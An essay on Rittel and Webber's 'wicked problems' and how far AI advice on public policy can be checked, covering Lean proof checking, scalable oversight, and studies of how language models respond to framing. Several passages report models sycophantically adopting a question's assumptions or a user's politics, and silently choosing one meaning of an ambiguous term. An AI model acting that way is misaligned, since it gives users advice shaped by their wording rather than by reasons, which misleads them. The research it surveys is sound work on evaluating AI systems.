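# Wicked problems and AI advice: which public questions have answers that can be checked

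## What Rittel and Webber meant by a wicked problem, and what it means to check an answer

A wicked problem is a public problem that nobody can state definitively, that has no clear point at which the work on it is finished, and whose solutions are better or worse instead of true or false. The term comes from Horst Rittel, a professor of the science of design at the University of California, Berkeley, and its standard definition from an article he wrote with Melvin Webber, a professor of city planning there. Their article, *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), lists ten properties that separate such problems from the "tame" problems of mathematics, chemistry and chess. It had more than 15,000 references on Google Scholar by the time Pesch and Vermaas revisited it in *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber's Dilemmas* (2020).

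Rittel and Webber had in mind professional planners, whom governments hired to decide where roads should go or how a city should rebuild its slums. People now ask AI systems the same questions. Anyone who receives an answer, from a planner or an AI, needs some way to check whether it is good, and several of the ten properties describe what makes this difficult or impossible.

### Where the idea came from

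The term "wicked problem" appeared in print in December 1967 in *Wicked Problems*, a two-page guest editorial in *Management Science* (Churchman, 1967). Churchman credited the term to a recent seminar of Rittel's, where it referred to ill-formulated social problems in which the information is confusing, the many clients and decision makers hold conflicting values, and nobody can see how the effects will spread through the whole system.

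Churchman, a systems theorist at Berkeley, worried about how his own profession handled wicked problems. Operations research uses mathematical models to find the best way of running something, and its practitioners tended to solve one piece of a wicked problem and leave the rest to a manager. Churchman thought this tamed only the growl of the beast, and he proposed the severe moral principle that whoever tames part of a wicked problem, but not the whole, does wrong. He doubted that telling the manager which part remained unsolved would be enough, because after months of data collection and a large computer program, the manager would still believe that most of the problem was under control. Much the same doubt applies to a fluent answer from an AI system that ends with a disclaimer.

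Rittel and Webber presented their joint paper in Boston in December 1969, at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Rittel gave his own version in a talk in Karlsruhe in the autumn of 1971, which a Norwegian business journal printed the next year. In November 1972 Rittel and Webber circulated a nearly final text of *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* as a Berkeley working paper (Rittel and Webber, 1972), and *Policy Sciences* published the article in 1973.

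Rittel and Webber were criticising systems analysis, a planning method developed in the military and space programmes. In his Karlsruhe talk, *On the Planning Crisis*, Rittel set out its textbook sequence: understand the problem, gather information, analyse it, generate solutions, assess them and pick the best, implement it, test it, and modify it if necessary. He said the NASA missions would not have taken place without the method, but the results disappointed when analysts applied it to urban renewal, health care and law enforcement. By 1971 many large American projects had lost some or all of their funding, and systems researchers in the aerospace industry were losing their jobs by the thousands. Rittel and Webber also found only a few small successes from a budgeting system that required federal agencies to spell out the outcomes they wanted. Rittel knew these methods first-hand, having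 worked as an operations researcher in a German machine factory and taught the subject before he moved to Berkeley in 1963.

Meanwhile, people were protesting in courts, streets and election campaigns against highway routes, redevelopment schemes, school programmes and the conduct of the police. Rittel and Webber were puzzled that the social professions came under attack just as they were becoming competent. They thought this was partly because the professions had already solved the easy problems. Almost everyone wanted paved streets, clean water and sewers, so a planner could treat the goal as settled and look for the cheapest way to reach it. With the problems that remained, different groups wanted different things, and people asked who gained and who lost as well as what it cost. Rittel thought the most dramatic case was urban renewal, where residents revolted against being "planned at"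 however good the new buildings were.

### Tame problems, wicked problems and the ten properties

A tame problem has a clear goal and an agreed way to tell whether someone has reached it. Rittel and Webber's examples were solving an equation, working out the structure of an unknown chemical compound, and forcing checkmate in five moves. A tame problem can still be hard. Mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but they knew all along what a proof would have to show.

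Rittel and Webber's examples of wicked problems were locating a freeway, adjusting a tax rate, modifying a school curriculum and confronting crime. They used "wicked" in the sense of "tricky", comparing such problems to a malignant tumour, a vicious circle, a leprechaun and a lion. They said that they did not mean to imply malicious intent, though Churchman had been less careful and wrote of an "even evil quality". They did find moral fault with a planner who treats a wicked problem as if it were tame. The psychologist Robin Hogarth's term "wicked learning environments" refers to something different, settings in which feedback is missing, late or misleading, so that people learn the wrong lessons from experience.

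The ten properties, in plain words, are these:

1. Nobody can give a definitive formulation of the problem, meaning a full statement of what it is, with its causes and limits.
2. The problem has no stopping rule: nothing in it tells the planner that the work is done.
3. Solutions are good or bad, not true or false.
4. No test of a solution is immediate, and none is final.
5. Every solution is a one-shot operation, which planners cannot undo or repeat cheaply, so every attempt counts.
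6. Nobody can list all the possible solutions, or all the means that a plan may use.
7. Each problem is essentially unique, however closely it resembles earlier ones.
8. Any such problem can be seen as the symptom of some other, larger one.
9. Several explanations fit the problem, and the choice among them determines the remedy.
10. The planner has no right to be wrong.

Rittel had listed eleven properties in Karlsruhe, so the number ten has no special significance. The extra one was that every formulation of a wicked problem already implies a solution, which the article includes in its first property.

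Rittel and Webber wrote that wicked problems include "nearly all public policy issues". Rittel in his talk called all essential planning problems wicked, and Churchman had left the seminar with the impression that only "the arena of play", in which he included academia, was exempt. Rittel and Webber's article supports its broad claim with four examples and no survey of policy questions, and later critics have disputed the claim.

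Rittel and Webber also rejected a remedy that many planners of the time hoped for, an ideal "cybernetic" planning system, meaning one steered by feedback. As part of governing, it would continuously and simultaneously search out goals, identify problems, forecast changes beyond anyone's control, invent strategies, simulate and evaluate their effects, monitor statistics on the population, and feed errors back so the next round could correct them. They called the system unattainable and doubted that it was even desirable.

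Rittel and Webber named several barriers, including theory too weak for decent forecasts, too little intelligence for the task, and political groups whose aims differ too much for any system to pursue a single goal. A more capable machine might lower the first two barriers, but it would not lower the third, because better forecasts do not give groups with different aims a shared goal.

Pesch and Vermaas found that references to the cybernetic model, and the warnings that went with it, seem to be absent from the literature on wicked problems. But Barnett, in *The wicked city*, finds the ambition behind the model again in a recent "science of cities", whose proponents promise to predict and manage urban systems from large quantities of data.

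Rittel also had a view on what computers could contribute to planning. He divided planning into generating options, which he called the easiest thing in the world, and narrowing them down. He said a computer might help with the first but could do nothing for the second, because narrowing down is an exercise of judgement. That is out of date as a description of what machines can produce, since an AI system will rank five freeway routes and recommend one when asked. But Rittel's caution rested more on his view that no authority places one person's judgement of a plan above another's, and an AI system's ranking is one more judgement in that dispute.

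### Three ways to check an answer

A check here means any procedure that lets someone other than the adviser find out whether an answer is right or good. The three main kinds have different requirements.

One way to check an answer is to run a fixed procedure that gives the same result whoever runs it. Rittel described scientific objectivity as inventing such a procedure. A proof checker is the purest example. Mathematicians can write an argument in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a computer to test every step, and a small core program called the kernel accepts or rejects it.

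In November 2026, this kind of check settled one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. The Riemann Hypothesis, which Maier (2026) traces to 1859 in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, says that all the non-trivial zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on a single line. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean. He published no readable paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the result on 21 November, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

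The certification answered four questions from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had posted them eight days earlier. Does the statement in Lean mean the same as the hypothesis in ordinary mathematical language? Does the code compile? Does it really prove that statement? And does the proof depend on a bug in the kernel? The last was a concern because in September the security firm Trail of Bits had found a bug in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that is a few lines long. A check by procedure is only as sound as the program that performs it, so the mathematicians who examined Alpöge's code ran several independent checkers on it, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

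A person has to answer Buzzard's first question, which is whether the formal sentence matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann Hypothesis. The kernel can confirm only that the code proves that sentence. The person's task was small here because the library already contained an accepted statement, but people still had to agree on the formulation before the procedure could start.

In the second kind of check, qualified people apply agreed criteria. Rittel and Webber had this in mind when they wrote that other competent people can independently check a proposed chemical structure and will normally reach an unambiguous answer. Until recently, mathematicians checked proofs this way too. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 129 pages and took months to check (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026). The theorem has since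 passed the first kind of check as well. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had produced a complete Lean proof in 11 days.

Checking by people is slower, but the people who do it usually come away understanding the answer. AI proved a weaker relative of the Riemann Hypothesis earlier in the autumn, and human experts then worked through the proof and came to understand it, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The Lean certificate for the full hypothesis establishes that the proof is correct but, as Torres points out, does not explain it. People can check an answer only if they agree on which criteria count and who is competent to apply them.

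The third kind of check is to act on the answer and look at the result. A chess player can play out the recommended moves, and anyone can judge on Tuesday evening whether Monday's forecast of rain for that day was right. Rittel and Webber observed that solutions to tame problems can be tested this way on the spot, and that the few people involved control the test. They don't need to understand why the answer works, which makes the test attractive to someone who could never follow the adviser's reasoning. But the result must arrive in time to be useful, and people must agree on what would count as success and have some idea of what would have happened otherwise.

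### Checking an adviser who knows more than its user

All three checks can take far less work than finding the answer. Alpöge's work with Claude took months, for example, and the certification took a day. Checking is easier because it tests only the candidate that the search kept, while the search also has to go through the ones that fail. Someone looking for two prime numbers whose product is 8,633, trying the primes in order from 2, reaches the first factor, 89, on the twenty-fourth attempt. Someone who is given the answer "89 and 97" can check it with a single multiplication. With numbers hundreds of digits long, the search becomes enormous but the multiplication stays easy.

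How much work an answer saves depends on its form. A bare statement that the Riemann Hypothesis is true would have been of very little use, even if correct, because nobody could have confirmed it without redoing the work. The 17 million lines were very useful because they gave the checkers something to run. Checking can still be slow, and it took months for Wiles's 129 pages.

This gap between finding and checking lets a person rely on an adviser more capable than themselves. If the user can check the answer, the adviser's ability and motives hardly matter, because a dishonest or careless answer would fail the check. The Lean community declared "full confidence" in Alpöge's proof the day after its release, in an announcement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). That confidence did not depend on anyone understanding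 the argument. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose reaction Torres summarises, expects that distilling the ideas will take years. AI researchers call methods for supervising AI systems whose work people could not evaluate unaided "scalable oversight", and many of these methods assume that checking is easier than finding.

Without a check, the user has to trust the adviser's competence and honesty, which are harder to assess the more capable the adviser is. Suppose a city council asks an AI system where to build a freeway. A proof checker can't verify a freeway route. Engineers can verify the load calculations for the bridges and still disagree about which neighbourhood should be beside the road. The council could build the freeway and watch the results, but by then it would already have moved residents. For each of the ten properties, we need to know which of the three checks it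 removes, and whether it removes that check for the whole answer or only part of it.

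## No fixed question and no point at which the answer is complete

Lean could certify the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis because mathematicians had already agreed on the statement to be proved. People have no agreed statement of the problem of poverty or street crime. Five of the ten properties concern this gap: formulation (1), stopping (2), the list of solutions (6), symptoms (8) and rival explanations (9). They belong together because Rittel and Webber reason that a problem with no definitive formulation has no stopping rule.

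### How the stopping rule disappears

With a tame problem, someone can write down everything a competent solver will need. A chess problem consists of a position, the rules and the instruction to mate in five. Rittel and Webber argue that no planner can do this for a wicked problem, because the information worth collecting depends on the remedy the planner has in mind. A planner who thinks better schools would reduce poverty asks for exam results, and one who favours better clinics asks for medical records. A planner would have to think of every conceivable solution before gathering all the relevant information.

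Rittel and Webber use poverty as an example. They start with the obvious formulation, low income, and ask what causes it. The cause might be a weak regional or national economy, or a labour force that lacks skills. If it is a lack of skills, the problem includes the schools, and the planner has to find out where in the school system it lies. Poor physical or mental health might also be a cause, which brings in the health services. They then list cultural deprivation, spatial dislocation, problems of ego identity and a lack of political and social skills, ending with "and so on".

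Anyone who names a cause on this list is also proposing a remedy. Someone who says that deficient mental health services are part of the poverty problem is proposing to improve them. If the deficiency is a lack of community centres, the proposal is to open some, and if the centres give poor treatment, the proposal is to train their staff better.

Rittel and Webber's list of explanations for street crime includes some that contradict each other. It names too few police, too many police, too many criminals, inadequate laws, too many guns, cultural deprivation, deficient opportunity and "phrenologic aberrations". Someone who accepts "too few police" will hire officers, while someone who accepts "deficient opportunity" will look for jobs programmes. Rittel and Webber knew of no procedure for picking the correct explanation, and thought people mostly pick the one that suits their intentions and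 the actions open to them. Researchers have since tested some of the explanations, including whether more police reduce crime.

Each of these causes has causes of its own. Street crime may be a symptom of deficient opportunity, which may be a symptom of something else, and logic does not determine the level at which a planner should address the problem. A high level makes the problem too broad to act on, while a low level can do harm because a small improvement may entrench the arrangement that causes the larger problem. Rittel and Webber give the example of an office that saves money by computerising its procedures but becomes harder to restructure later. They also observed that people tend to see problems at a level below their own, so a police chief asked about the problems of the police will probably request better hardware.

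A wicked problem has no stopping rule, because working out a solution and understanding the problem are the same activity, and there is no criterion for when a planner understands the problem well enough. The chains of cause and effect also have no end, so more work might always turn up a better solution. Planners stop for reasons outside the problem. They run out of time, money or patience, or they decide that the plan is good enough.

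Rittel and Webber overstate the link between problem and solution when they write that finding the problem is "the same thing as finding the solution", because a remedy does not have to match the cause. A cash payment raises a poor household's income whether the household became poor through illness or a factory closure. A diagnosis can also leave the remedy open, since a city that blames guns could buy them back, license them or prosecute more owners. In the same passage, they claim more carefully that specifying the problem specifies the direction in which to look for a treatment. Such differences of wording matter because McCall and Burge (2016), in *Untangling wicked problems*, complain that later authors have read the theory in ways that conflict with what Rittel and Webber wrote.

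Whyte and Thompson (2011), in *Ideas for How to Take Wicked Problems Seriously*, make a weaker claim that is easier to defend: every formulation of a problem implies some solutions and keeps others out of consideration. If people treat climate change as an economic problem, carbon trading is an obvious response, and they may never consider responses that aren't economic. Even this weaker claim is a problem for anyone checking an answer, because an answer can be excellent within one formulation and still omit the remedy that would come first under another.

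Whyte and Thompson also ask when anyone could stop being concerned about climate change. They are asking when the problem ends, while Rittel and Webber's planner wants to know when the analysis can end. Someone who reads an AI system's report on climate policy is in the planner's position. The problem will go on for decades, but the report has to end somewhere, and the reader needs to know whether it ends there for a good reason.

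### What happens when the question goes to an AI system

A user who asks an AI system how many more officers a city should hire has already chosen an explanation of street crime, while a user who asks how the city should reduce crime leaves that choice to the system. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that models often adopt the question's framing, and that small changes in wording can change what they recommend.

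Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user. The usual test compares the model's answer with the user's stated belief and with an accepted correct answer. *ELEPHANT* (2025) points out that this test cannot be applied to most of what people ask. Someone who asks how to approach a "difficult coworker" has stated no belief that a researcher could score, but a model that gives tips on handling difficult people has accepted that the coworker is difficult. A question about how many officers to hire contains the same kind of assumption. *SWAY* (2026) tested six models on moral judgements, preferences and debate topics, and found that they leaned towards whatever the question presupposed.

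The most direct evidence on policy questions comes from Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*. They asked ten models questions about ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and scored each answer on a five-point scale from one side of the issue to the other. In one treatment they changed only the loaded terms, asking the same question, for example, about "undocumented migrants" and about "illegal immigrants". This moved the average answer by 0.74 points towards the side that uses the term. Among the seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the swap switched the answer to the other side in 16.9% of the matched pairs.

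Together, the three closed models reversed in 4.2% of pairs. On multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed in at most 0.9%. Terminology moved answers on Gaza and gun control by more than a point, but answers on immigration by only 0.28 points.

A second treatment comes closer to what Rittel and Webber meant by a formulation. Before asking about immigration policy, the researchers mentioned either the pressure immigration puts on public services or its contribution to economic growth. Such premises moved the answers by 1.14 points on average, and the effect was usually larger when the models wrote freely than when they picked from a list. A third treatment kept the questions the same but gave the model a short biography of the user. Answers to users described as liberal and as conservative differed by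 between 0.61 and 1.48 points, depending on the model. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference.

Not all of these shifts are mistakes. Asking about immigration and public services is somewhat different from asking about immigration and growth, and may deserve a different answer. *SWAY* similarly points out that a model that ignored everything its users said would do well on the paper's sycophancy measure and still be useless. But users see only the answer to their own version of the question. Two neighbours who disagree about immigration could each ask the same system in their own terms and come away with support for opposite policies.

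*Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) found similar effects when it studied the environmental attitudes of 31 models, using questions from a long-running German survey. Most of the models expressed greener attitudes than the average German respondent. The study also asked the models what emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide costs society and what it "should" cost. For most models, the first figure was at least as high as the second. The paper suggests that "should" brings in further considerations, such as the burden a price puts on people. That would be a sensible reason for the two figures to differ, but a user who asked only one of the questions would not know that the other had a different answer.

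The researchers also asked models how much they would invest to preserve ecosystems. The same model's answer could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question asked for billions or trillions. The researchers are cautious about this result because language models handle large numbers badly and the questions may have been poorly posed. Still, the unit used in the question shouldn't change how much a model would invest, so an answer that depends on it can't be a considered valuation.

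Only three models were tested for the effect of the user's identity. An opening such as "I am a CFO" moved a model's position on two 0-to-10 attitude scales by an average distance of 1.93 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.63 for Grok 4.1 and 0.74 for GPT 5.2. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Wording can also change whether a user gets a firm recommendation from a model. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) gave seven models high-stakes decisions with the same odds stated either as gains ("90% survive") or as losses ("10% die"). The recommendation changed category in 32.41% of 6,644 comparisons. In 98.1% of those changes, the model moved into or out of "uncertain" rather than between yes and no.

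*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models depend less on a question's wording when they can look up information first. Models could open up to four of seven information cards before choosing between a safe option and a gamble, worded in terms of either gains or losses. The gap between the two wordings shrank in most models, but it came within the paper's acceptable limit of ten percentage points in only two of the 18 combinations of model and card limit. Wording still swayed the choice in ten combinations, and the other six were inconclusive. The paper also cites work by Ge and colleagues that found reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, largely insensitive to gain and loss wording, so the effect is not universal.

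When a user leaves the formulation of a problem open, the AI system has to supply one. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes what happens when a term has several legitimate meanings and a model applies one without disclosing the choice. In one of its examples, a manager asks for the most "qualified" candidate in a pile of CVs. "Qualified" could refer to productivity, leadership or how well someone works with the team, but the model's answer may be just a name, with no sign that other meanings were possible. The paper cites wicked problems as a case where losing the other meanings is serious, because the choice of framing decides what counts as harm and whose interests matter. The argument is conceptual, and the paper does not measure how often this happens.

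People often settle what an ambiguous term means. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that when a court or a medical body does this, it follows a known procedure under its own name, and others can appeal. A chatbot user often doesn't know that the chatbot has chosen a meaning they could dispute.

*A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a policy for such cases. If the premises allow only one answer, the system should give it. If they allow several, it should ask which criterion the user wants to apply, answer conditionally ("if you care most about X, then..."), or recommend one and state the assumptions behind it. The paper also warns against the common evasion of calling two options equally good, which is a claim about their value that the system may have no grounds for. The policy would let the user see which formulation of the problem the answer depends on, though it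 would not supply the missing formulation.

### Options that drop out

Rittel and Webber illustrate the open-ended list of solutions with ideas for reducing street crime, some deliberately absurd: disarm the police, repeal the laws that make certain acts crimes, promote ethical self-control, shoot all criminals, or give would-be thieves free loot. Nobody has drawn up rules that fix the permissible moves in social policy, as the rules of chess do for chess. Deciding whether to look for more ideas and which ones to take seriously therefore requires judgement.

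Any answer from an AI system involves some of that judgement. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) measured which climate change solutions become more or less common in a language model's answers after post-training. A base model has learned only to continue text, and post-training is the further training that makes it follow instructions and behave like an assistant. The study compared base and post-trained versions of models from eight open families. It also included larger post-trained versions, four inexpensive models from major developers, and ClimateGPT, a model specialised in climate questions.

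The researchers asked all 29 models to describe in a sentence the best or most promising way to deal with the climate crisis or adapt to it. They worded the request in the same 64 ways for every model and sampled 50 answers to each wording from each model, for a total of 92,800 answers. They used another model to extract the key terms and grouped these into 48 topics. They checked a sample by hand and found that the grouping was right 89% of the time. To measure diversity, they converted each term into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated the average distance between the terms in a model's answers. They then used a statistical model to estimate how post-training and size changed the odds that an answer would mention each topic.

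The base models gave the most diverse answers. Post-training reduced this diversity, and the larger post-trained models gave even less varied answers. Renewable energy became more common in the answers than before, with the largest increase of any approach, while alternative economic systems and socio-political approaches became rare. One base model in Google's Gemma family produced a call for social transformation that treated climate change as a matter of economic justice. Its post-trained version produced an answer proposing a rapid move to renewables together with carbon capture.

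Peter and colleagues report that renewable energy became "almost 50 times" more likely to appear, but this is based on a ratio of odds. The odds in the large post-trained models were about 45 times those in the small base models. If a base model mentioned renewables in 10% of its answers (odds of 1 to 9), multiplying the odds by 45 would raise the share to about 83%. That increase is still very large, but it is roughly eightfold.

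Nuclear energy appeared less often in the open models' answers after post-training, but much more often in those of the four inexpensive commercial models, which also favoured carbon pricing. Prompting these four to brainstorm before answering restored some variety, though alternative economic systems still almost never appeared. ClimateGPT's answers remained closer to those of the base models.

The researchers repeated the comparison for poverty and homelessness, so the results can be compared with Rittel and Webber's own example. Measured diversity fell from 0.71 in the base models to 0.59 in the large post-trained ones. The odds of mentioning retraining rose about 11-fold, and those of mentioning a universal basic income about 27-fold. The odds of mentioning reform of the rules for landlords fell to about a twentieth, and those for pension reform fell slightly further. Retraining fits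 the formulation in which the poor lack skills, and a basic income fits the one in which they lack money. Reforming the rules for landlords fits the one in which other people charge the poor too much for housing, and that formulation had almost vanished.

A narrower range is not necessarily worse. Post-training also removes nonsense and abuse, as Peter and colleagues acknowledge, and a base model's habits are not a standard for what an answer should contain. They also asked for a single sentence, which forces a choice that a longer answer could avoid. But the models received the same request before and after post-training, so the request alone cannot explain the change. A user who sees only the finished answer cannot tell that it could have mentioned landlords.

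### When more study stops being worth its cost

Economists would object to the step from "more work might always help" to "there is no stopping rule". The possibility of a better answer is a reason to continue only if the expected improvement is worth more than the work. The usual rule is to go on studying as long as

E[max V after new information] − max E[V] > cost.

V is the value of an option and E is an average over what might turn out to be true. The first term is the average value of the choice people would make after seeing the new information. The second is the value of the option that looks best now. The difference is what the information is worth to them.

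Suppose a city can pay poor households a cash supplement, whose effect is known, or set up a training programme that may fail. Job seekers value the supplement at 10. They value the programme at 30 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and the probability that it works is 0.3. Without further study, the programme is worth 0.3 × 30 = 9 on average, so they should take the supplement. If a study first settled whether the programme would work, they would choose it three times in ten and keep the supplement otherwise. Their average value would then be 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16, a gain of 6 over taking the supplement without a study.

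Pensioners also value the supplement at 10, but they expect to gain less from a thriving labour market, so they value the programme's success at 12. With the same study, their expected value is 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 10 = 10.6, a gain of 0.6. If the study costs 2, job seekers should continue and pensioners should stop, although both groups apply the same rule to the same evidence.

| Group | Value if the programme works | Gain from full information | At a cost of 2 | At a cost of 0.1 |
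|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job seekers | 30 | 6 | Continue | Continue |
| Pensioners | 12 | 0.6 | Stop | Continue |
| Taxpayers | 8 | 0 | Stop | Stop |

AI systems make research cheaper. At a cost of 0.1 (last column), the pensioners would want the study too. Taxpayers who value the programme's success at 8 would not want the study at any price, because they would choose the supplement whatever it found. A lower cost removes some disagreements about when to stop researching, but somebody still has to decide whose V to use.

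Lawyers who search files for evidence can apply the rule almost mechanically. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) gives the example of a document that costs £5 to read and is worth £200 in avoided litigation if it proves relevant. The firm knows what it is looking for and can express both the cost and the benefit in pounds. The paper adds that no real piece of evidence can be worth more than full information, so stopping is certainly right once full information would cost more than it is worth. Even when full information would be worth its cost, an actual study might not be, because it will be imperfect.

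The rule also takes the list of options as given. Suppose someone points out that the city could cap rents, and that job seekers would value this at 20 for certain. That suggestion is worth more to them than a perfect study of the other two options, which would have brought them to 16. No calculation about the supplement and the programme could have revealed it. Rittel and Webber anticipated this limit when they wrote that setting up the space of solutions and the measure of performance is the wicked part of an optimisation model, and probably matters more than the subsequent search for the optimum. So the economist's rule supplies a stopping point only after someone has chosen a formulation.

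AI research systems do not reliably stop where such a rule would stop them. In 76.5% of runs on *SeekBench*, a test cited by *DoGBench* (2026), search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents correctly judged that their searches were turning up nothing useful, but kept searching. Doubling the number of searches allowed led small models that were told the limit to make 61–71% more searches, and they did no better. A separate program that counted the agents' judgements and then forced an answer ended the search at the same point whatever the limit.

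These questions had known answers, so the researchers could tell when an agent had enough evidence. A long report on poverty can't be checked against a known answer, and its length may reflect only the budget the developer set. Rittel and Webber similarly describe a planner who stops when the money runs out.

### Simon's reply: structure arrives piece by piece

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave a different view of such problems in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). The paper appeared in the same year as Rittel and Webber's but does not mention them. Simon calls a problem well structured to the extent that it meets certain conditions, such as having a definite test for any proposed solution and a space that contains every state the solver might consider. He argues that hardly any real problem meets them all. Even a whole game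 of chess does not, because the opponent's moves keep changing what the player has to solve. In his view, the world presents ill-structured problems, and people give them structure as they work on them.

Simon's main example is an architect designing a house, a problem he calls well structured in the small and ill structured in the large. The architect starts with a budget and a rough idea of the client's needs, but no test for picking out the right design. The task brings to mind a list of things to settle, and each of them brings up others. The house needs a floor plan and a structure, the structure needs utilities, and the utilities include heating. By then the question is whether the heating system can keep the house at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is −5 outside, which an engineer can calculate.

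A navy designs a battleship in much the same way. Simon quotes an account from the 1920s in which the First Sea Lord sets out the speed, armour and guns he wants, and some fourteen departments then work on the engines, magazines, torpedoes and wireless. Their requirements conflict, so the departments agree on compromises at conferences, and the Board approves the result.

Simon asked whether machines would need a new kind of process to work on such problems, and he concluded that they would not. Reed (2016), in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, reviewed forty years of research and largely supported him, adding that the same principles apply differently as problems become less structured. AI systems have since shown that Simon was right on this point. When asked about poverty, an AI system will break the question into jobs, health and housing, raise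 considerations for each, and produce a plan.

Whether anyone can check the plan is a separate question. Simon describes several ways that designing can go wrong. A designer who works piece by piece may neglect how the pieces affect each other. A late decision can undo an earlier one without anyone noticing. The order of work also shapes the result, so an architect who begins with the façade will design a different house from one who begins with the rooms. And some criteria may "remain dormant" because nothing in the process brought them to mind. The landlords in Peter and colleagues' experiment are an example. A model relies on its training where the architect relies on memory, so it will seldom suggest an option that training has made rare.

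The battleship's designers had protection against these faults, because each department defended its own requirements and the Board had the authority to accept the ship. A city that works on poverty also has departments, and its council can vote for a plan. But the First Sea Lord had fixed what the ship was for before the work began, whereas people who lose the council vote can still say that the council misunderstood the problem, and nothing in the plan proves them wrong.

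One adviser might divide poverty into skills, health and transport, and another into wages, rents and benefits. Each can turn the parts into well-structured questions, such as which training course raises earnings most, and answer them all correctly. Their plans will still differ, and the correct answers within each plan do not show which division to use. Splitting a question into parts can make much of the answer checkable, but the choice of parts is still a way of formulating the problem.

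### What a user can still check

A user can't confirm that an answer rests on the right formulation of the problem or that it covers every option. They can still apply two narrower tests without expertise in the subject.

A user can ask the question again in different words. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* recommends doing this with the user's own model and question, since models differ so much. Someone who asked how many officers to hire could start a new conversation and ask how the city should reduce crime, then ask again with a different suspected cause. Leaving out any hint of one's own politics also helps. If the question includes probabilities, the user can first put them all in the same standard form. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, this cut the rate of changed recommendations from 34.20% to 6.68%.

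If an AI's recommendation changes when the user replaces "undocumented" with "illegal", the stated reasons did not produce it, and the user has little reason to rely on them. If naming a different suspected cause changes the recommendation, then it depends on that cause, and the user can ask what evidence there is for that cause.

Consistency across rewordings is only a weak test of an answer. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models on questions in law, medicine, finance and robotics, and found that a high score on each wording doesn't guarantee that the answers agree. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly under each of two wordings may get different questions wrong each time, and so contradict itself on up to 40% of them. A consistent model may also leave out the same thing every time. Peter and colleagues used 64 wordings, and mentions of alternative economic systems stayed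 near zero across most of them.

In the second test, the user looks for such omissions by naming an option and checking whether the answer considered it. One serious omission shows that the answer was incomplete, but finding none doesn't prove that it was complete. A second AI system is a poor source of options to check, because the models in Peter and colleagues' study tended to omit the same topics. They cite an earlier comparison in which 27 models produced a narrower set of claims than a basic web search, so a search may turn up more. The user can also ask people who live with the problem. Tenants, for example, would probably have mentioned landlords.

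When the user asks the system about the missing option, the reply calls for some caution. A model that tends to accept a question's assumptions may well respond favourably to any option the user raises. A favourable reply about rent control is therefore not evidence that rent control would work, but the user now knows that the first answer left it out.

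## Better or worse instead of true or false

Suppose an AI system does consider landlords and recommends that the council cap rents. Many people could judge such a plan, and Rittel and Webber call them "equally equipped, interested, and/or entitled" to do so. Chemists can test a proposed formula against criteria they already share, but none of these judges can set a rule that the others must accept. They judge the plan "better", "worse" or "good enough" depending on their interests, values and ideology.

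Being equipped, interested and entitled are different things. A housing economist is equipped to judge a rent cap, a landlord has an interest in it, and a tenant who knows no economics is entitled to judge it because she will live with the result. An AI system might become better equipped than any economist, but the tenant would still be entitled to judge the cap.

### Three meanings of "no true answer"

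The statement that wicked problems have no true or false answers conflates three claims that have different consequences for someone reading an AI system's answer.

Calling answers better or worse instead of true or false can mean that there is no fact of the matter. Rittel and Webber seem to intend this when they deny that social problems have "definitive and objective answers". Suppose that only people's values bear on whether a city should favour its present tenants over people still looking for a flat. An AI system that says yes is then neither right nor wrong, and a more capable system would be no closer to the truth. A user could still ask whether the system has described the competing views fairly, but should give no weight to its confidence in its answer.

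Calling an answer better or worse can also mean that there is a fact only once somebody has fixed the values. Rittel and Webber allow for this when they say that talk of optimal solutions makes no sense "unless severe qualifications are imposed first". If the council decides that it cares only about keeping present tenants in their homes for the next five years, the question of which of three policies does this best has an answer, even for people who dislike the aim. Whether or not an AI system may choose the aim, it should at least state it as a condition of its advice. An expert can then check whether the recommended policy best serves the aim, and a user who rejects the aim can reject the advice without disputing any evidence.

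Saying that a question has no true or false answer can also mean that there is an answer but nobody knows it. For example, if the city caps rents, landlords will withdraw some number of flats from the market over the next ten years. Rittel and Webber's complaint that theory is too weak for decent forecasts concerns questions like this. An AI system should answer them with a range or a probability. Its forecast can be wrong, and a better system may come closer, so dismissing such a question as a matter of opinion excuses bad forecasts.

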